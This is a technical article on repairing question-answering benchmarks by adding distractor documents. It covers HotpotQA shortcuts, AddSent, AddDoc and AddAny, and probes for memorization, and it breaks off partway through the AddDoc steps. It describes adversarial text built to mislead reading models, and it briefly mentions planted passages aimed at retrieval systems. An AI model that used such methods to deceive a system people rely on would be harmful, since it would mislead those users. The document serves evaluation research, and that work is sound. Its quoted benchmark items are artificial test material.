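# Adding Distractor Documents to Benchmark Contexts to Remove Shortcuts While Keeping the Original Answer Valid

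## What the edit does and the three conditions it must meet

Question-answering benchmarks measure how well a language model finds and combines information in text. Each item gives the model a question and a *context* of one or more documents. A scorer then compares the model's reply with the *gold answer*, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Many items contain a *shortcut*, a single cue that picks out the gold answer without the reasoning that the item's designers wanted to test. The cue is often a few words that the question shares with one sentence of the context. One repair is to add a *distractor*, a passage that fits the same cue but offers a different answer and does not support the gold one. The cue then no longer singles out the gold answer, which a model can still find by reasoning as intended.

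A well-known example from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia, asks what the father of the Danish footballer Kasper Schmeichel was "voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992". The IFFHS is the International Federation of Football History & Statistics, which gives yearly awards, and the gold answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". This is also true outside the benchmark, since the IFFHS lists Kasper's father, Peter Schmeichel, first for 1992 with 118 points, against 28 for the runner-up.

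The intended route has two steps. The text on Kasper gives his father's name, Peter Schmeichel, and the text on Peter gives the award. A question that requires combining facts from two or more documents is a *multi-hop question*. The documents containing those facts are its *supporting documents*, and Peter Schmeichel, who links them, is the *bridge entity*. On the same question, a language model trained with *AT²PO* (2026), a method for agents that search over several turns, found the father's name, searched for "Peter Schmeichel IFFHS 1992" and answered correctly.

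Jiang and Bansal (2019) pointed out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that a reader can also skip the first step, identifying Kasper's father, by looking for a sentence that contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992". Only the sentence about Peter has all three. Lecture slides by Bansal (2019), *Interpretability and Robustness for Multi-Hop QA*, show two passages from the original context that match only some of these words. The IFFHS voted Edson Arantes do Nascimento (Pelé) World Player of the Century, but in 1999. The handball player Kasper Hvidt was voted Goalkeeper of the Year, but his text mentions neither the IFFHS nor 1992.

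Jiang and Bansal removed the shortcut by adding one more document, an altered copy of the text on Peter. In the version on Bansal's slides, it describes a fictitious "R. Kelly Schmeichel", also a Danish former footballer, "voted the IFFHS World's Best Defender in 1992 and 1993". "World's Best Defender" is the *planted answer*, the wrong answer that a reader would reach by following the shortcut. R. Kelly Schmeichel is not Kasper's father, so the gold answer is still correct. The neural network they tested answered "World's Best Goalkeeper" on the original item, but "IFFHS World's Best Defender" when the new document was in the context.

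### The three conditions

Jiang and Bansal write an item as a triple (C, q, a): the context C, the question q and the gold answer a. The edit turns it into (C′, q, a). Only the context changes, and the new context has to meet three conditions:

1. **Validity.** The answer a is still correct for q given C′, and no other answer is.
2. **Closeness.** C′ stays close to the original example.
3. **Shortcut removal.** No shortcut in C′ leads to a single answer.

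An edit can easily break validity by accident. *GuardRAG* (2026), a paper on defending retrieval systems against planted text, contains passages that illustrate the problem. They concern the same question and the same wrong award, but in them the IFFHS votes *Peter Schmeichel, father of Kasper*, the World's Best Defender, which contradicts the supporting document. A careful reader then has two conflicting reports about the right man and no way to choose between them from the text, so a model that answers "World's Best Defender" has not necessarily reasoned badly. An attacker wants this conflict, but in a benchmark it would make the item unfair.

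Validity and closeness come from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, who worked with single paragraphs. They defined an adversary as a function A that takes an example (p, q, a), where p is the paragraph, and returns a new example (p′, q′, a′). The function may also take the model f as an input, so that it can tailor the edit to that model's weaknesses. The model's adversarial accuracy is its average score on what the function returns:

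Adv(f) = (1/|D|) · Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here the sum runs over the examples in the test set D, and v is the score of the model's answer on one example. Jia and Liang argued that this average is meaningful only if a human judges a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′, and the new example is "close" to the old one.

Jia and Liang appended a sentence to the paragraph and left the question and answer unchanged, although the definition would allow an adversary to rewrite those too. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII (John Elway), they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model switched its answer to Jeff Dean. Because the question and answer are fixed, the edited example is valid as long as the new text doesn't contradict the gold answer. They defined closeness only loosely. A benchmark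 builder can usefully take it to mean that the edited example should differ from the original only as much as removing the shortcut requires, since any further difference could also lower the score.

An adversary that leaves the example unchanged would satisfy both of these requirements, since the original is valid and nothing could be closer to it. Jia and Liang's main procedure does return the original whenever human checkers approve none of its candidate sentences. Jia and Liang judged whether an edit had worked by how far models' scores fell. Jiang and Bansal added a third condition, shortcut removal, which concerns the text of the example instead, so a builder can check it before running any model.

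### Shortcut removal as a set of candidates

Jiang and Bansal describe the edited example as one in which the shortcut leads to two possible answers. Sets make this exact. For a given cue, let S(C) be the set of answers in the context C that fit the cue, and let Q(C) be the set of answers that fit the whole question. A shortcut exists when S(C) = {a}, that is, when the cue alone returns the gold answer and nothing else. After the edit, two statements must hold together:

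- S(C′) contains a and at least one other answer, so it has two or more members.
- Q(C′) = {a}, so the full question still returns exactly one.

The Schmeichel example, counting only the documents described above, works out as follows.

| What the reader matches | Answers in the original context | Answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "voted" | World's Best Goalkeeper, World Player of the Century, Goalkeeper of the Year | the same three, plus World's Best Defender |
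| "voted", "IFFHS" | World's Best Goalkeeper, World Player of the Century | the same two, plus World's Best Defender |
| "voted", "IFFHS", "1992" | World's Best Goalkeeper | World's Best Goalkeeper, World's Best Defender |
| the full question | World's Best Goalkeeper | World's Best Goalkeeper |

The original distractors already kept the weaker cues from singling out the answer. Only the most specific cue still did, so that is the row of the table the new document has to change. After the edit, a model that follows the shortcut and then guesses between the two answers will still be right half the time.

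The condition covers every shortcut, including those the builder did not have in mind. If the new document had described a man with a different surname, a reader looking for "Schmeichel" along with the three cue words would still have found a single answer. The version on Bansal's slides keeps the surname, so this search also returns two answers. In practice, a builder can test only the cues that somebody has thought of, so shortcut removal is easier to disprove than to prove.

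For some questions, no edit can satisfy both statements. Jiang and Bansal give the example of a question about who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. One document identifies *The Babadook* as that debut and names its producers, so the question never required two documents. Any passage that offered a rival answer to the same cue would have to name other producers for Kent's first film, which would contradict the gold answer. S and Q coincide here, so an edit cannot enlarge one without enlarging the other.

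This use of "shortcut" is narrower than the usual one in the literature. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as statistical correlations in the data that let a model score well without acquiring the intended knowledge. Those correlations are properties of a whole dataset, whereas a candidate set belongs to one item and can have a single member whether or not any model has learned to exploit it.

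### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can mishandle an edited input in two opposite ways. It is *oversensitive* if a harmless change alters its output, as when imperceptible noise in a photograph makes an image classifier change its label. It is *overstable* if it fails to distinguish inputs whose meanings differ. Jia and Liang, who drew this distinction for reading comprehension, illustrate overstability with a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and another about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. An overstable model treats the two sentences as the same, though they report different facts about different people.

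Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, built edits of both kinds for dialogue systems. A system's reply should stay the same when "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle", but should change when "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee". One of their systems, trained on technical-support chats, was too sensitive to paraphrases and not sensitive enough to negation. Its score for matching the technical verbs of the reference reply was 5.94 on normal input. The score fell to 4.25 on machine-written paraphrases, which mostly keep the meaning. With added negations it was 6.06, although these should have moved the replies away from the reference.

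The distractor edit exposes overstability, and Jiang and Bansal describe their own work in those terms. It can look like a test of oversensitivity because the correct output stays the same, which is why Ho and colleagues file it under "label-preserved" edits. The sentence about R. Kelly Schmeichel shares nearly all its words with the sentence about Peter but differs in who won and what he won. A model that accepts the new sentence as a statement about Kasper's father has missed that change of meaning. The particular wrong answer helps show why a model failed, because a model that follows the shortcut will tend to give the planted answer, while one thrown off by unfamiliar text could go wrong in many ways.

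Newer models have the problem too. *CRiT-QA* (2026) presents a multi-hop dataset whose contexts contain plausible but wrong reasoning chains, and reports that large language models do substantially worse on it than on standard datasets. The dataset also contains counterfactual facts, which stop models from answering from memory, so the distractors probably do not account for the whole drop.

### How HotpotQA is made and scored

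Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write the questions for HotpotQA's 112,779 examples from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and to mark the sentences that support each answer. About three quarters of the examples were meant to be bridge questions. For these, the researchers picked two paragraphs joined by a hyperlink, so that the linked entity could serve as the bridge. In one of their examples, which asks when Radiohead's singer was born, a reader must first identify Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. The remaining questions compare two entities of the same kind, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. Jiang and Bansal left the comparison questions unedited because a single document rarely holds facts about both entities.

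In the relevant version of the benchmark, each context has ten documents in shuffled order: two supporting documents and eight distractors. Yang and colleagues chose the distractors with a search program that ranks Wikipedia paragraphs by the words and word pairs they share with the question. The crowd workers never saw the distractors, so they could make sure that a question drew on both supporting documents, but not that the distractors contained a rival answer to its last step. The distractors lowered accuracy only modestly. Yang and colleagues' baseline model gave exactly the gold answer to 44.4% of development questions with all ten documents, and to 48.4% with only the two supporting documents.

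Jiang and Bansal read 50 randomly chosen bridge questions and found a shortcut in 26. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of questions were answerable from one of the two paragraphs. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 6% covers questions for which one paragraph holds all the evidence, as with *The Babadook*, while the 26 are questions for which a cue happens to single out one answer among the ten documents provided. A better distractor can stop the cue from singling out that answer.

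The two standard scores for short answers like these come from *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the single-paragraph benchmark used by Jia and Liang. *Exact match* (EM) is the share of replies that are identical to the gold answer. *F1* is the average word overlap between the reply and the gold answer. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first lowercases both texts and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision P is the fraction of the reply's words that also occur in the gold answer, recall R is the fraction of the gold answer's words that occur in the reply, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With "World's Best Goalkeeper" as the gold answer, four possible replies score as follows.

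| Reply | P | R | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's Best Goalkeeper | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| IFFHS World's Best Goalkeeper | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 | 0 |
| World's Best Defender | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| IFFHS World's Best Defender | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 | 0 |

A model that gives the distractor's answer still gets two thirds of the F1 credit, because two of the three words in the planted answer are also in the gold answer. Jiang and Bansal therefore reported exact match, adding that the overall trends were the same under F1. F1 was safer for Jia and Liang, who took each planted answer from a fixed list with one entry per answer type instead of altering the gold answer. Where the gold answer was "Prague", the planted one was "Chicago", which shares no word with it. But exact match can give a correct reply no credit, as in the second row, where the extra word "IFFHS" reduces the score to zero.

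## Finding the shortcut before editing

Before writing a distractor, a benchmark builder has to know whether the context contains a shortcut and which cue creates it. The usual test is to remove something the intended reasoning needs and see whether a person or model still finds the answer. For example, without the document on Kasper Schmeichel, a reader can't learn from the context who his father is, so one who still answers "World's Best Goalkeeper" has reached the answer without the intended reasoning.

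A reader who answers correctly in this test either did not need the missing text or guessed well. The item may still contain a shortcut if the reader answers wrongly, because another reader may notice a cue that this one overlooked.

Researchers can run this test in two ways. They can train a model on the incomplete input, as in the studies that the survey by Ho and colleagues groups under "artifact-based models". Such a model picks up cues that run through the whole dataset, whether or not other models rely on them. Researchers can also give the incomplete input to a model that is already trained, which shows whether that model can answer without the missing text. The scores below, from 2019 and 2020, are historical. They show what the benchmarks allowed, but today's models have other strengths, above all a much larger memory.

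### The question without any documents

The most drastic version removes the whole context. Ho and colleagues report that on one task of bAbI, a set of reading exercises about short artificial stories, a model trained on the questions alone got 91% right, against 93% for the best standard model. Multiple-choice benchmarks are especially prone to shortcuts. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) describes a baseline by Chen and Durrett that used only the answer options. It did almost as well as models that processed the documents one sentence at a time, even when the researchers greatly increased the number of options.

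When there are no options to choose from, a correct answer without documents usually comes from memory. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, screened for this on MuSiQue, a benchmark that composes multi-hop questions from single-hop ones. The language model Qwen3.8-27B answered 16 of the 463 test questions (3.5%) without any passages, even though the scoring accepted any reply that contained the gold answer. They dropped those 16 questions. They warn that the screening is valid only for the model used to do it, and that it reduces the role of memory without eliminating it.

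### Only the first words of the question

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) kept HotpotQA's documents but cut each question to five words, starting at the question word. For example, a question about the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* became "What government position was held". The shortened question doesn't mention the actress, the role or the film, so it leaves out the first step of the reasoning, which is identifying the actress.

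The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 52.13, so it kept more than three quarters of its score. The five words still indicate what kind of answer is needed, and a context of ten paragraphs often contains only one plausible answer of that kind.

### One paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues designed this model so that it could not combine documents. It uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

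The full-question F1 score of 67.08 was close to the best on HotpotQA's public leaderboard in March 2019, which was 69.76 on a separate test set. A high score was therefore not evidence that a system joined facts. Nor does the score show that two thirds of the questions have a shortcut, because F1 gives partial credit and a model that guesses between two or three plausible answers will often be right. Min and colleagues did not measure this kind of guessing. On the comparison questions that need both documents, the model did about as well as chance.

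People could also use the shortcut. For 200 bridge questions, Min and colleagues gave graduate students the eight distractors and the document containing the answer, but withheld the other supporting document. The students scored 82.06 F1, compared with 87.37 for a different group who saw all ten documents.

Mavi and colleagues report a related comparison by Xiong and colleagues, in which one model received all the supporting passages and another received only the passage with the answer. The first scored 50.96 EM and the second 49.43. But a model with only one passage to read hardly needs a cue to find the right one, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether HotpotQA's distractors remove shortcuts.

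### One supporting document removed

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, turned the idea into a probe that works on any model. "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, or handling each supporting fact without using the other. Their example question is which country gained independence in the year the Cold War began. One supporting fact is that the Cold War began in 1947, and the other is that India became independent that year. If no other document mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

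For a question with two supporting documents, f₁ and f₂, the probe has three steps:

1. Remove f₁ from the context, ask the question, and record the answer a₁ and the model's confidence in it, s(a₁).
2. Restore f₁, remove f₂, and record a₂ and s(a₂).
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence. If it is the gold answer, the model can get the item right without ever seeing the two documents together.

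There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n supporting documents into two groups, so four documents give seven divisions. Success on any one division counts.

XLNet, a strong language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. To estimate how much of this came from disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues took the lower of its ordinary score and its probe score on each question. That left only 17.5 points for joining facts, about as many as a much simpler older model had. To judge the dataset instead of the model, they trained XLNet on the probe itself, and it reached 59.8 F1. They also checked the method on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't join facts across paragraphs. As expected, it scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions.

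If a model already knows one of the facts, it can connect that fact properly with the document it still has, but the probe will count this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged this problem, which has grown as models have become larger. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) ran the probe on Llama-2-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The model scored 44.2 F1 on 5,000 probe examples and 68.7 on 4,174 original ones. They took this as confirmation that HotpotQA contains shortcuts, but the model's memory could explain part of the probe score just as well.

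Tao, Yuan and colleagues (*REALHOP*, 2026) repeated the deletion test on three recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For each question that a model answered correctly with the full context, they removed the evidence for one step at a time. Their *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR) is the share of these deletions after which the model no longer gives the gold answer, with every question weighted equally. As a control, they deleted irrelevant text of similar length. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another multi-hop benchmark, whose makers generated its questions from templates.

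| Benchmark | Correct, full context | Correct, irrelevant text removed | Correct, one step's evidence removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

On HotpotQA, the model still answered correctly after about five in six deletions. Tao and colleagues list three possible reasons: the model recalls the answer, finds it through evidence the benchmark's makers did not mark, or follows a surface cue.

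A rough calculation suggests that surface cues are not the main one. Suppose each deletion removes one of HotpotQA's two supporting documents. On a typical bridge question, one of the two deletions removes the answer itself. A model that relied only on the context would fail in that case, so BNR would be at least 50%. This may not apply to some questions. About 21% of the development set are comparison questions, and Mavi and colleagues cite a finding that both supporting passages mention the answer in about 20% of questions. Even if the answer survived every deletion on all of those, BNR would still be around 30%. The actual BNR is 16.6%, so the models must often have supplied a missing fact from memory or found the answer in one of the distractors.

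This is compatible with the 3.5% in the question-only test. The models and questions differ, and a model may also recall the single link that a deletion removes even when it can't recall the whole chain of facts. Screening with the question alone will miss such cases.

Deletion can also mislead in the other direction by making an item look sounder than it is, because a model may detect that a step is missing and decline to answer. Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features such as length and the words a passage shares with the question. It distinguished complete MuSiQue contexts from ones with a step missing in about 92% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead replaced the bridge entity in the later document with another name, the same kind of classifier was right only about 57% of the time.

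That substitution would also be a good test for benchmark builders. In the Schmeichel item, the builder would replace Peter's name with a different one in the document about the award. A model that still answers "World's Best Goalkeeper" has either memorized the fact or answered without matching the award to the person.

### Asking about each step separately

Another test keeps the full context but splits the question into steps, which the model answers separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, used a program to split HotpotQA bridge questions in two, and human annotators checked 1,000 of the results. When asked in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective, one model correctly answered 1999. When asked which film that was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

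Tang and colleagues tested three leading systems. Each system got at least one sub-question wrong for between 49.8% and 60.4% of the questions it answered correctly. Exact match inflates these figures because it rejects "1986 to 2013" when the gold answer is "from 1986 to 2013". Under their looser matching rule, the range is about 38% to 49%. In the most common pattern, the system got the first sub-question wrong but the second and the whole question right, as one would expect if it skips the first step.

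Bhuiya and colleagues gave the same 1,000 questions to Llama-2-13B. On 10.7% of them, about a fifth of those it answered correctly, the model got the whole question right but a sub-question wrong. It did this less often than the older systems. On another 25% of the questions, it got both sub-questions right but the whole question wrong, which is a failure to combine facts and doesn't involve a shortcut.

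This test is weaker evidence than deletion, because a system trained on long questions might fail on short ones because of their wording. But it does show which step in the chain fails. *Omanic* (2026) can be used to run the test on current models. It has 967 four-step questions, with sub-questions and intermediate answers written by human annotators and reviewed by experts.

### Identifying the cue

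None of these probes reveals which cue a reader used. For keyword matches, a builder can look directly. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, wrote a rule that needs no model. Take the five words on each side of the answer and discard common words such as "the" and "in". Call the remaining set S, and call the words of S that also occur in the question O. The item has a word-overlap shortcut if

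|O| ≥ 2 and |O| / |S| ≥ 0.65.

They chose both thresholds after labelling 40 examples by hand.

In the Schmeichel item, the answer appears in the phrase "and was voted the IFFHS World's Best Goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993". If we count only the words of that sentence, S is {voted, IFFHS, 1992, 1993}. The question contains the first three, so |O| = 3, the ratio is 0.75, and the rule flags the item.

The rule misses some shortcuts. In another item from Jiang and Bansal, the question is where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The answer is Mumbai, and no distractor mentions a headquarters, so that word alone is enough to find the answer. The rule counts six content words around "Mumbai": business, solutions, company, headquartered, Maharashtra and subsidiary. At most two of them occur in the question, so the ratio is at most 0.33 and the item passes as clean.

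The rule can also raise false alarms because it checks only the text around the gold answer. If an existing distractor contains the same words, the cue already leads to two answers and needs no repair. A builder should search the other documents for the overlapping words before writing a new distractor.

On a small subset of HotpotQA, the rule flagged 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%), well below Jiang and Bansal's hand count of 26 in 50 (52%). The samples differ, but a strict rule that misses one-word cues should find fewer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it flagged 56 of 5,791 (1%). This low rate does not show that the dataset is free of shortcuts, because answers there survived deletion as often as on HotpotQA.

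Position is another cue in 2WikiMultiHopQA, because many answers appear in the first sentence of a paragraph. When Ho, Nguyen and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into each paragraph, the exact-match score of a model trained only to give answers fell by about 13% in relative terms.

They left out the *entity-type shortcut*, explaining that no existing dataset could prevent it. A reader using this shortcut needs to know only what kind of thing the question asks for. In an example from Min and colleagues, the question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is meant to learn from the document on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The words next to that answer don't appear in the question, so the overlap rule scores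 it zero.

A question can avoid the word-matching shortcut and still have the entity-type shortcut. Jiang and Bansal recommend questions whose last step is not too specific, and they cite the one about Corliss Archer as a good example because "What government position" offers few words to match. Min and colleagues use the same question to illustrate the entity-type shortcut, since only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position.

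A builder can find such cases by listing everything in the context that has the right type and checking whether there is more than one candidate. The type has to be narrow enough. For the Corliss Archer question, "person" would have produced several candidates, while "actress with a government position" produces one.

### Which shortcuts a new document can repair

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand according to what made them answerable from one paragraph. Their categories are useful to benchmark builders because a question's category largely determines how to fix it.

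| Category | Questions out of 100 | Example | Would a competing document help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both documents | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught | Not needed |
| Weak distractors | 35 | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer | Yes |
| Redundant evidence | 26 | The shipbuilding industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures | No |
| Asks for a single fact | 8 | The release date of an album by the band Poison | No |
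| Wrong or ambiguous gold answer | 4 | – | No |

Adding distractor documents is necessary only when the existing distractors are weak. A document about another actress with a government post, or another animal with a former name, makes the cue fit a second answer. An added document can do the same for keyword matches like the one in the Schmeichel item. Min and colleagues also tried to retrieve stronger distractors from Wikipedia.

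The Kaiser Ventures question appears to have two conditions, but the company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the part about shipbuilding. Adding a document that names another founder would contradict the gold answer. Distractors can't fix the question about Jennifer Kent's first film either, because one document answers all of it. Jiang and Bansal found that question after the edit, while examining items that the model still answered correctly despite the distractors. By then, the model's correct answer could easily have passed for robust reasoning.

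A builder can catch such items earlier by reading only the document that contains the answer and checking which of the question's conditions it establishes. If it establishes all of them, or enough that only one answer in the world fits, the builder has to rewrite or drop the question. The builder can add a distractor if the document leaves open a condition that another person or thing could fail, as the sentence about Peter's award leaves open whose father he is.

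Memorization needs separate treatment because it is a property of the model, not the item. Adding a document does not remove memorized facts, so a model that has memorized Peter Schmeichel's award can answer correctly despite the distractor about R. Kelly Schmeichel, without any information about Kasper. Replacing the names in the question and documents with invented ones prevents this. Because models memorize different facts, the question-only and deletion tests must be rerun for every new model, but the documents need checking only once.

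## Building a distractor by substitution rules

When weak distractors cause the shortcut, the builder has to write stronger ones. The earliest methods use rules to swap a few words in a text that already fits the cue, so that the new text still fits the cue but concerns a different person or thing. Jia and Liang's AddSent starts from the question, while AddDoc, which Jiang and Bansal designed for HotpotQA, starts from the supporting document that contains the answer.

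Both procedures find replacement words with GloVe, a published table of *word vectors*. It lists 100 numbers for each word, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. The distance between two words u and v is

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u₁₀₀ − v₁₀₀)²]

In a word-embedding space, words that people use in similar ways lie close together. "NBC" is near "ABC" and "Delhi" is near "Mumbai". Such pairs suit a distractor because a reader looking for a television network or an Indian city might accept either word. But synonyms also lie close together, and replacing a word with its synonym can spoil the item.

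### AddSent starts from the question

Jia and Liang illustrate AddSent with a SQuAD question about the American television network ABC: "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent turns this question into a distractor in four steps.

1. **Change the meaning of the question.** Replace nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. Replace names and numbers with the nearest GloVe word that has the same part of speech. Here "domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, stop and keep the original example.
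2. **Choose a planted answer.** Find out which of 26 types the gold answer belongs to, and take the one planted answer that Jia and Liang assigned to that type. Their software recognized the gold answer here only as a proper noun, for which the planted answer is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** Apply one of about 50 rules for rearranging questions. The rule that fits this question produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
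4. **Have people repair and filter the statement.** Five crowd workers each correct it independently, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the gold answer. AddSent then tries every approved version on the model under test and keeps the one that draws the worst answer.

The distractor sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. At the beginning, it would sit where readers expect a topic sentence, and in the middle, it could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

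Step 1 keeps the gold answer valid. The new sentence is about NBC and foreign distribution, so it doesn't affect which ABC division handles domestic distribution. It also limits which shortcuts the distractor can remove. A reader who matches "division", "television" and "distribution" now finds two answers, but one who looks for "ABC" still finds only the original, because step 1 replaced that word in the distractor.

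This matters for an item like the one about Kasper Schmeichel's father, where the shortcut is to match the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992". AddSent's rules would change the year and probably the federation's name. The resulting sentence could distract a model that matches loosely, but an exact search for all three words would still lead only to "World's Best Goalkeeper".

AddSent is also less effective on short questions. Jia and Liang looked at the questions that BiDAF Ensemble, one of the models they tested, originally answered correctly. Of those it still got right under AddSent, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Changing one word of a long question leaves many others to match, but in a short question the changed word may be the only one that linked the sentence to the topic.

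The procedure needs eight crowd workers for each statement, which is expensive for a large benchmark. *Power in Numbers* (2024) describes a cheaper version in which the language model GPT-3.5 writes five sentences per question, following a few handmade examples. A filter discards a question if the model returns the wrong number of sentences or if a sentence contains the gold answer, which removed 15% of the test questions. The filter can't replace the crowd workers' check, because a sentence can contradict the gold answer without containing it.

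### Random sentences and searched word strings

Jia and Liang built three variants of AddSent. *AddOneSent* draws one of the approved sentences at random and never consults the model under test.

*AddAny* drops grammar altogether and searches for the ten words that do the most damage:

1. Start with ten words drawn at random from a list of common English words.
2. Go through the ten positions in random order. For each position, collect 20 random common words and all the words of the question as candidates.
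3. Try each candidate x in that position and keep the one that minimizes the model's expected score, Σ P(â) · F1(â, a). The sum runs over the model's possible answers â, P(â) is the probability the model gives to each, and a is the gold answer.
4. Stop as soon as the model's most probable answer has an F1 of zero. After three unsuccessful passes, add four new random starting strings and search all five for three more passes.

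For a ten-word question, one pass over one string takes 10 × 30 = 300 queries to the model, so a full search takes 900 + 4,500 = 5,400 queries. The search also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. *AddCommon* runs the same search without using words from the question.

Jia and Liang ran all four procedures on 1,000 SQuAD questions with two 2016 reading systems, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each in a single and an ensemble version. The scores below are averages over these four models.

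| Procedure | Text added to the paragraph | What it needs from the model under test | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Its answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its answer probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Its answer probabilities | 6.7 |

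AddAny lowers scores the most but is the least useful for repairing a benchmark. Its strings are gibberish and contain no rival answer, so anyone who reads the text as language can still follow the cue to one answer. AddCommon's ten common words have no planted answer and no deliberate overlap with the question, yet they lower these models' scores nearly as much as AddOneSent's grammatical sentence, which has both. The comparison isn't quite fair, since AddCommon tunes its words to each model and AddOneSent doesn't. But it shows that a large drop can come from fragility alone, so a builder should not judge a distractor only by how much it lowers scores.

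Jia and Liang also tested AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve models they had not used while developing the method. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, while people were much less affected. The models' individual AddOneSent scores average 46.6, so about 29 points of the loss come from adding an approved sentence and another 10 from picking the worst one for each model. When one of the four main models lost a correct answer under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases.

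A shared benchmark should use the same text for every model, as AddOneSent does. With AddSent, two models may be tested on different sentences for the same question, which makes their scores harder to compare. Sentences chosen to mislead one model also mislead others. The single Match-LSTM model scored 27.3 on the sentences chosen against it and 32.7 on those chosen against the single BiDAF model. AddAny's strings transfer poorly to other models. Those tuned against the single BiDAF model lowered its score to 4.8, but Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on them.

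These scores are now dated. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) tested ELECTRA, a newer but still small language model, on passages with AddSent's sentences added. EM fell from 78.16 to 53.99 for a version with 14 million parameters, and from 85.46 to 68.90 for one with 110 million. Training on such sentences closed most of the gap for the larger model.

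### AddDoc starts from the supporting document

AddDoc's worked example is the question of where Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. A reader can answer it from the word "headquartered" alone. *Ask to Understand* (2022), a paper on generating sub-questions, splits it into which company Warrier worked for and where Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters. The first answer is in the document on Warrier, and the second, "Mumbai, Maharashtra", is in the document on the company.

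AddDoc edits the context as follows.

1. **Copy the supporting document that contains the gold answer.** Here that is the text on Tata Consultancy Services. If both supporting documents contain the answer, run the procedure once for each.
2. **Choose a planted answer.** Look among the ten nearest GloVe words for one that has no run of more than three letters in common with the gold answer. "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". If the answer has several words, change only one of the content words, as in "World's Best Defender". If no neighbour qualifies, draw a replacement at random from all the answers in the development set.
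3. **Replace the answer throughout the copy.** No mention of Mumbai may remain.
4. **Replace the title throughout the copy.** Draw a new one at random from the titles of all documents in the development set. The draw here was "Valencia Street Circuit", so the company becomes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" and its parent, the Tata Group, becomes the "Valencia Group".
5. **Remove any link to the other supporting document.** If the copy mentions that document's title, here "Sachin Warrier", replace it with another randomly drawn title.
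6. **Insert the copy.** It takes the place of one of the original distractors, so the context still has ten documents. A second document with the same new title goes in too, so that the title itself doesn't become a cue.

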